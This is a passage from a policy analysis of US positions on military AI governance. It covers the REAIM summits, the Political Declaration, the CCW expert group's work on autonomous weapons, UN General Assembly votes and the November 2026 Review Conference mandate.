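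Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. The total had risen to 40 three weeks later, when Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) published its commentary *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries, not including the United States or China.

| REAIM summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
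|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 according to RSIS, more than 60 according to Reuters | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

Washington's reasons for not joining are unclear. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Either could explain the American decision, and neither implies that Washington had abandoned its own declaration. China sent a delegation that promoted "human-centered" military AI and urged prudence, according to a foreign ministry statement quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S.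 and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Many of the governments that Washington had recruited signed even though the United States did not. Of the 45 that the State Department named as endorsers in November 2023, 34 are on the Spanish list, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The list also includes Chile, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines, which were not among the 45. Support for voluntary principles on military AI has therefore continued without American leadership, though on a smaller scale than in Seoul. Whether REAIM will continue is uncertain, because the summit ended with no announcement of a fourth. RSIS argued that any future meeting should focus on carrying out principles rather than writing another document.

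### Can practice come before rules?

Without outside checks, a government can endorse the declaration, change nothing and still get the credit. Israel had endorsed it by October 2024. In April of that year, Arms Control Today asked Stewart about reports that Israeli forces were using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. Stewart would not discuss the reports but said the United States hoped countries would take steps to prevent automation bias. Israel's endorsement gave the other members no right to ask how its forces checked a machine's recommendations.

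Stewart defended the approach by arguing that governments need a common understanding before they can write enforceable rules. States do not agree on what AI is, and the technology changes quickly enough to make a fixed text obsolete. She was open to a binding agreement "eventually". Her model was the American campaign against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which began as a political commitment. About 155 countries had supported it in a UN vote, and 37 had gone further with national statements or domestic legislation. She hoped such steps would make a treaty easier to reach.

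The comparison also exposes a weakness in her argument. Other states can see a missile destroy a satellite, and the debris stays in orbit as evidence, but they cannot see whether a foreign navy has trained its operators properly or tested its software in realistic conditions. A promise about internal procedures therefore depends on governments disclosing what they do, while one about visible conduct can build trust with little formal reporting.

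Stewart's order of work was still reasonable in early 2024, when many endorsers had barely begun to use military AI and would have had little to report. But it depended on the exchanges continuing and producing something later negotiators could use, and by November 2026 nothing of that kind was public. Even short national statements on who approves high-consequence systems and how operators are trained would have helped.

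## What has the United States sought in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

Mallory Stewart wanted governments to work on practice before binding rules. The United States had taken a similar position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since before the Political Declaration. It wants to keep the talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and use them to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons, without creating a new ban. The Biden and Trump administrations both held this position, and in November 2026 the United States went into a major CCW conference asking for five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

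### Who represented the United States

State Department lawyers led the American delegation in 2019, and Pentagon officials made up about a third of it. The United Nations (2019) participant list for that year's GGE sessions names 14 Americans, six of them lawyers, judging by their titles. Josh Dorosin, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, headed the delegation. His two alternates were Charles Trumbull, another State Department lawyer, and Shawn Steene of the Pentagon, who later co-wrote the commentary on the Political Declaration.

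The list names neither ESC nor any other State Department policy office. It gives only titles, such as "policy adviser", so someone from ESC could have attended. The list also predates the earliest dated evidence, from December 2020, that ESC's mission included AI. American working papers do not help either, because they name only countries. ESC's job notice mentioned international delegations but named no forum. There is therefore no public evidence that ESC led this work, and there is good evidence that it did not in 2019.

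### The American position up to 2024

Early American statements, collected in the US government's *CCW Treaty*, favoured learning more about autonomous weapons "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes". In 2024, the United States gave a much fuller account of its views in a 16-page submission to the UN secretary-general.

The submission starts from the claim that international humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions and regulations that autonomous weapons need. It argues that the law binds states and people, not machines, so the commander who relies on a weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the weapon itself need not be able to. It also argues that the law does not forbid weapons that select and engage targets. Its examples include two naval defences, the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, whose use has caused no legal controversy.

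The submission also explains why the United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", which many treaty supporters use, and refers to human judgment instead. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Conversely, a US Air Force system does what the pilot wants by taking control from the pilot when a jet is about to hit the ground and returning it once the danger has passed. These examples are good reasons to word a rule on human control carefully, but they do not show that such a rule is unnecessary.

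On security, the United States thought it "premature" to conclude that autonomous weapons make wars more likely to escalate, arguing that responsible states had deployed them for years without that result. This argument is weaker because most of its examples are defences against missiles and other projectiles. Their record provides little evidence about weapons that search for human targets.

The United States wanted the GGE to clarify how existing rules apply before identifying whether any gaps remained. It said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, but it did not rule out new law forever. It strongly opposed any parallel process that might undermine the GGE.

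### The draft articles of 2023

The main US proposal was a set of draft articles submitted in 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined them by the following year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The United States described the articles as understandings and clarifications of existing law and measures to carry it out, although the title sounds like that of a treaty.

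The articles have two tiers. The first covers weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States must not design autonomous weapons to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- conduct engagements that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
- conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

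The second tier regulates every other autonomous weapon. A combatant may rely on a machine to identify or attack targets, but only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful can depend on how well the machine is likely to perform the function, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. Commanders may need to limit where and when a weapon operates, monitor it in use or warn civilians. States should provide controls that operators can readily understand, along with guidance, training and suitable rules of engagement.

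Many treaty supporters accept the two tiers but disagree with the United States about what belongs in the first and whether the result should be legally binding. The first two American prohibitions restate what the law already forbids for any weapon, and only the third is specific to autonomy. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, went further and called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Pakistan submitted a rival paper to the GGE in 2024 on the elements of a legal instrument. The Red Cross also holds that existing law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of these weapons.

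Suppose an army sends armed drones into a valley to attack anyone carrying a rifle. Under the draft articles, this could be lawful if the commander had good reason to think that only enemy fighters were there, knew how reliably the software recognised them, and confined the drones to a suitable area and time. The safety of a farmer with a hunting rifle would depend on the commander getting all of that right. Türk's rule would prohibit the army from using the drones at all, because they target people.

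### The expert group's report

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE its first three-year mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. By December 2025 this draft already contained two propositions central to the American position: humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and it imposes obligations on states and people rather than machines (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025).

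A growing group of countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 of them in September 2025, and a year later the number exceeded 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but the states also gave their view in a paper that the United Nations (2025) published for the November 2025 CCW meeting. They called the text a work in progress and "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate".

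*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September 2026, the last day of the GGE's final session, that agreement was in doubt. The group adopted its report by consensus that day, after cutting some of the text. Delegates discussed the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France said other subjects still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

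Unlike Austria, campaigners named the delegations. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which favours a treaty, blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the September text.

The American delegation was pleased with what remained. It praised members for agreeing on a characterisation of these weapons, which had "long eluded" the group, and for explaining how control and human judgment relate to each other. The United States had shifted slightly on the need for a working definition, which it once thought unnecessary. By 2024 it conceded that disagreement over which weapons were under discussion was driving delegations apart.

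For the next stage, the delegation asked for a multiyear mandate with more sessions per year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. These exchanges closely resemble what the Political Declaration's working groups were supposed to do, though the delegation did not mention the declaration in that statement.

### Votes in the General Assembly

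The United States has changed its votes on autonomous weapons more than its arguments. It supported a resolution in 2024, opposed one in 2025, and opposed another on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the 2026 vote, 163 countries were in favour, five were against and nine abstained. The other four opponents were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

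The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States prefers the CCW as a forum, and an "instrument" need not be binding, so it most likely objected to the call to negotiate, although it could have opposed the resolution because of another paragraph. The United States had been friendlier to the Assembly in its 2024 submission, where it said the Assembly could make a valuable contribution by helping to build common understanding for the GGE.

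### The Review Conference of November 2026

When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, the United States had proposed a five-year mandate for talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. Britain, Germany and France took a middle position by proposing negotiations that left the legal status open, a Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters.

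A clear majority of states supported a binding instrument, although the counts vary. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 supporting countries worldwide before the conference, and published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through it. The Straits Times describes the supporters as most of the CCW's 128 parties.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. It describes a specific sequence of drafts, but the last sessions were closed, and parts of the sequence rest on what delegates reportedly said. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder publicly criticised the outcome.

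| Date | Wording under discussion, according to Løvold |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
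| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

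The 2023 mandate already used the words "consider and formulate", so that option would have sent the experts back to the task they had just finished. The final wording is stronger because it calls for an instrument, not merely its elements. But dropping "protocol" probably matters more than dropping "negotiate", because states can draft a treaty while calling the work elaboration, whereas an instrument may turn out to be a set of guidelines.

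Løvold attributes the last refusals to Russia alone. The Russian delegation reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This fits Russia's public statement in September that the GGE should remain a forum for discussions. Løvold also accuses the United States of gradually weakening the text, but he does not attribute any specific deletion in November to the American delegation.

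He concludes that both governments got what they had sought, but that is only partly true of the United States. It avoided a commitment to binding rules and kept its power to block the final text, but it did not get the five years it had sought, and the mandate does not say that the instrument will be non-binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the verb "elaborate", the 2028 date and the absence of any commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel.

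### Voluntary norms and a binding treaty

Treaty supporters suspect that voluntary norms let powerful states look responsible while they put off binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said before the conference that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be a "meaningless waste of resources". Delay is harmful because armies already use AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

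The American record in the GGE gives reason to suspect that the United States is delaying a treaty. In 2024 it wanted to clarify existing law first and look for gaps afterwards. Two years later, after the group had agreed on a report, it said that the clarifying needed more time. Its 2024 submission did not define when that step would be complete or what would count as a gap, so the United States could postpone a treaty indefinitely without rejecting one. The proposal for five years of talks on a non-binding text, in the main forum for the subject, would have extended the delay into the next decade.

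The same charge is harder to make against the Political Declaration. Its endorsing states promise to promote its measures "without prejudice" to talks elsewhere, and in March 2023 the State Department (2023) called it "complementary to, but independent of" the GGE's work. Governments seem to have accepted this. Austria, New Zealand and Panama had joined the declaration's work by late 2024 and were among the seven that proposed treaty negotiations in 2026. The United States also opposed a treaty just as firmly after it stopped promoting the declaration. The "without prejudice" clause leaves endorsing states free to seek binding rules but commits none of them, including the United States, to accept any.

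American officials make two main arguments. One is that a ban could keep militaries from adopting precise weapons and leave them with older, "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. Better sensors might help a weapon tell a truck from a bus, and a machine that puts no soldier at risk can wait before it fires. The 2024 submission supports this argument with examples and reasoning but gives no figures on civilian harm. The effect would also depend on the treaty's wording. Türk's ban on weapons that target people would not stop a ship from shooting down missiles. The American objection has force against his ban on anti-personnel weapons, because it would prohibit such a weapon even if it proved better than a soldier at distinguishing civilians from combatants.

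The United States also warned in 2024 that efforts that lacked consensus or did not include all interested states could lead to fragmentation and divergent approaches. Some countries that disagree with the United States about a treaty share this worry. In a September 2026 statement, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and cautioned against moving the talks outside the CCW. India, which has a large military and wanted further deliberation, also warned against parallel sets of rules. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

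However, the argument is partly circular when Washington makes it, because the United States is one of the states whose absence would weaken a treaty. Still, if Løvold's account is right, Russia would have blocked negotiations in November even if the United States had changed its mind. He concludes that governments wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, which would mean starting without Russia and probably without the United States.
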